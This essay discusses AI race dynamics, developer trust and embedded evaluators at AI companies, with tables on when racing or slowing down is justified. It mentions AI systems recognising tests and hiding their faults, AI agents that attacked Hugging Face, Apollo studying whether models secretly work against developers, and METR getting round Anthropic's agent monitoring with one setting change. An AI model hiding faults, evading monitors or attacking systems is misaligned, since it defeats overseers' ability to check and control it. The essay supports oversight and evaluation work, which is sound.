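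It is hard to say whether real governments or companies face a trust dilemma. The argument is aimed at people who already believe AI will bring a decisive military advantage, and someone who expects AI to spread gradually can reject it. Companies also can't bomb one another's data centers, so the danger of war affects them less directly. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also supports the conclusion, using a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

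The two models can seem to conflict about openness because they concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it is harmful for teams to know about one another's capabilities, while in Katzke and Futerman's, cooperation becomes possible when each side knows whether the other is keeping an agreement. An inspector could report that a rival had stayed within a limit without revealing how close it was to a breakthrough.

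By that standard, companies may sometimes be open about the wrong things. In November OpenAI published data on how well its successive models predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) called this "an excellent sign" in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Outsiders can use the data to judge how fast AI is improving, but rivals can also use it to see how far behind they are.

### The case for trusting one's own AI more

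A builder can test and correct its own system but not a rival's. Suppose its tests would catch half of all dangerous systems, and its engineers could repair the ones caught. Its risks would then really be 10 percent if it raced and 5 percent if it slowed down, so it would be right to use a threshold of 15 percent. The overconfident builder made the same calculation without having such tests.

A builder also knows more about its own intentions than about its rival's. Suppose the rival is as competent as the builder, so its rushed system has the same 20 percent chance of getting out of control. If the builder also thinks there is a 1 in 8 chance that the rival would do something disastrous with a system it could control, q reaches 30 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). Many people would put the chance of disastrous use above 1 in 8 for an authoritarian government. A builder could therefore have good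 reason to race without thinking it is better than its rival at making AI safe.

But a builder's good intentions are less secure than they seem. Its leaders may change, its investors may push for other goals, or a government may take over the project. Katzke and Futerman's worry about the few people who would control a superintelligence also applies to the builder.

### The case against

Rivals use similar methods, so if making AI safe is hard for one, it is probably hard for all. Suppose rushed systems are equally risky whoever builds them, slowing down halves the risk, and the chances of winning are the same as in the first example. The builder should then race only if q is more than 1.5 times the risk from a rushed system. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to misuse a system that worked.

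| Risk from a rushed system | Race only if q is above | Race only if the chance of misuse is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 6% |
| 20% | 30% | 13% |
| 40% | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | 90% | 75% |

The harder it is to make AI safe, the more a builder has to distrust its rival's intentions before racing is justified. If a rushed system would probably get out of control, it matters much less who builds it. But people who think AI is fairly safe need only a mild suspicion of their rivals to defend racing.

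The builder also loses its advantage from testing if its AI can hide its faults. The claim that tests catch half of all dangerous systems has to hold for systems that can recognize a test, which are the most likely to pass when they shouldn't. The builder can't count the faults it has missed, so it may believe it has halved its risk when it has caught only the obvious faults.

The rival may be reasoning the same way. Suppose two equally careful companies would never misuse their AI, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent if both slow down and 20 percent if both race. If each thinks its own system is safe and the other's is dangerous, both will race and double the risk. A builder that wants an exception for itself should be able to name evidence that its rival couldn't also claim. Good intentions and a talented safety team wouldn't qualify, since every company says it has them.

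### Inspections that test both beliefs

Inspectors in both companies could check whether the rival was really slowing down and whether the builder's own AI was as safe as the builder thought. Even imperfect inspections could help. The table uses the earlier example in which both companies could slow down, but assumes inspectors have some chance of catching a company that breaks the agreement in time for the other to resume racing without having lost ground. It shows how likely the builder must think the rival is to keep its word for slowing down to be reasonable.

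| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat early | Builder that knows its own risks | Builder that halves its own risks |
|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 43% | Races whatever the rival does |
| 50% | 18% | 56% |
| 80% | 6% | 22% |

If inspectors catch four out of five cheats, a builder that knows its own risks could slow down even when it thinks the rival will probably cheat. The overconfident builder needs more reassurance, but it also has a reason to keep the agreement, because the rival would probably find out if it cheated. If the inspectors also convinced the overconfident builder that its AI was twice as dangerous as it had thought, it would move from the last column to the middle one.

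Inspection also creates what the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the transparency-security tradeoff. As Katzke and Futerman explain it, a country must reveal enough to prove it is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it endangers itself. An AI company has a similar problem, because an inspector who can see whether a new model is safe may also see how the company made it.

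### How embedded evaluators work

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models over the internet, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also miss weaknesses in the company developing the model, such as a monitor that doesn't cover every use.

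Embedded evaluators usually work in the AI company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting them use internal models, examine monitoring systems, read incident reports and interview staff. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power plants, banks and meat factories.

The evaluators and the company first agree on what the evaluators may see and publish. The company can give them its own computers, limit them to certain systems and log what they do. Working on site can protect the company's secrets better than working remotely, because nobody has to send passwords or sensitive files over the internet. The contract can also bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a time. American law similarly makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

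Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. A named senior employee would have to respond to the recommendations, and the evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body.

The record so far is short. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Changing one setting made the company's software misclassify the agents' activity, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. This is good evidence that inside access can reveal flaws that outside tests miss.

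METR and Redwood Research had narrower access when they investigated an incident at OpenAI that summer. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. But because they could talk to staff, they learned how OpenAI had put its data together and asked for a fuller set of transcripts.

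### What the companies promised, and what OpenAI agreed to

Amodei and Altman promised in September to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to use several independent evaluation organizations, give them the same access as highly privileged employees, let them publish their findings and protect them from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on real decisions.

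OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organizations. The table summarizes their work.

| Organization | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
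| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI also intends to have METR test its monitoring again.

The organizations have been open about the limits on their access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce calls this "not comparable" to the employee-like access Altman had promised.

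OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove unpublished information from its report, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on internal models. If Transluce found something similar, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings, but the public report would leave them out.

According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. The right soon proved useful when Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the project, as EconoTimes' *Apollo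 Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December. Outside researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreements and thinks the company chose credible partners, but he argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be backing away from it. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

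OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader and deeper access early in 2027. A company might reasonably start with limited access while it learns how to protect its secrets. If the next agreements are no broader, Mowshowitz's conclusion will be hard to avoid. In the meantime, the pilots can find problems, but finding none would be only weak evidence that OpenAI's systems are safe.

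### Who counts as independent?

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Goodfire is the most disputed of OpenAI's choices. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Refusing so much money could be a sign of independence, but OpenAI might still buy Goodfire, which gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

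The nonprofits have weaker ties. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies have given it free access to their models. For its report on four companies earlier in 2026, METR let each company decide which of its own unpublished information could appear.

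Access may influence evaluators more than money does. An evaluator can't do its main work without access to the leading companies, so it has a reason not to offend them, even if nobody pays it. Charnock and colleagues also point out that if assessments stay voluntary, a company that allows them takes on legal and reputational risks that others can avoid by refusing. A legal requirement for every company would reduce both problems, because no company could refuse an assessment to avoid those risks or to punish a harsh report.

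### Checking a rival's pace

None of OpenAI's four agreements is meant to check whether the company is slowing down. Charnock and colleagues mention such checks only as a possible future use for embedded evaluators. They would require an agreed limit, which doesn't yet exist, and evaluators who could see all of a company's large training runs. METR's access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is a step toward that, but an evaluator who sees one run can't tell whether there are others.

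Rivals would also have to believe the evaluators. Anthropic would learn little from a report on OpenAI if OpenAI had chosen the evaluators, decided what they saw and removed important details. It would help if the same organizations worked in every company under the same terms. A company might then worry that the evaluators would carry its secrets to competitors, so the rules on notes, devices and later employment matter as much for an agreement between rivals as for security.

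China is a much harder case. The September pledges came from leaders of Western companies, and a promise to let evaluators into those companies does not show what Chinese laboratories are doing. METR's published assessments include models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but METR worked without the companies' involvement, so it could test what the released models could do but not how the companies used more advanced ones internally. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

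Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They think a project to build superintelligence would stand out, because it would need the largest data centers and would not yet be part of a country's economy. They accept that countries could not control AI in general, because its civilian and military uses look alike and it will be everywhere. International nuclear inspections offer a partial model. Inspectors work at agreed points in facilities a country has declared, and the country can send people to accompany them and reject individual inspectors.

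That reasoning is less convincing now than it was in 2024. The most capable systems are commercial products, and companies use them to develop the next generation, so an inspector would have to tell a forbidden project from ordinary work in the same buildings. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power. Models are also harder to track than nuclear material, which is hard to make and leaves physical traces, because someone can copy a model's parameters onto a drive.

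Until the United States and China find a way to inspect each other, American companies could still slow down together by using up some of their lead. They would not have to trust China, but they would have to know how long their lead was, and the slowdown could last only as long as the lead.
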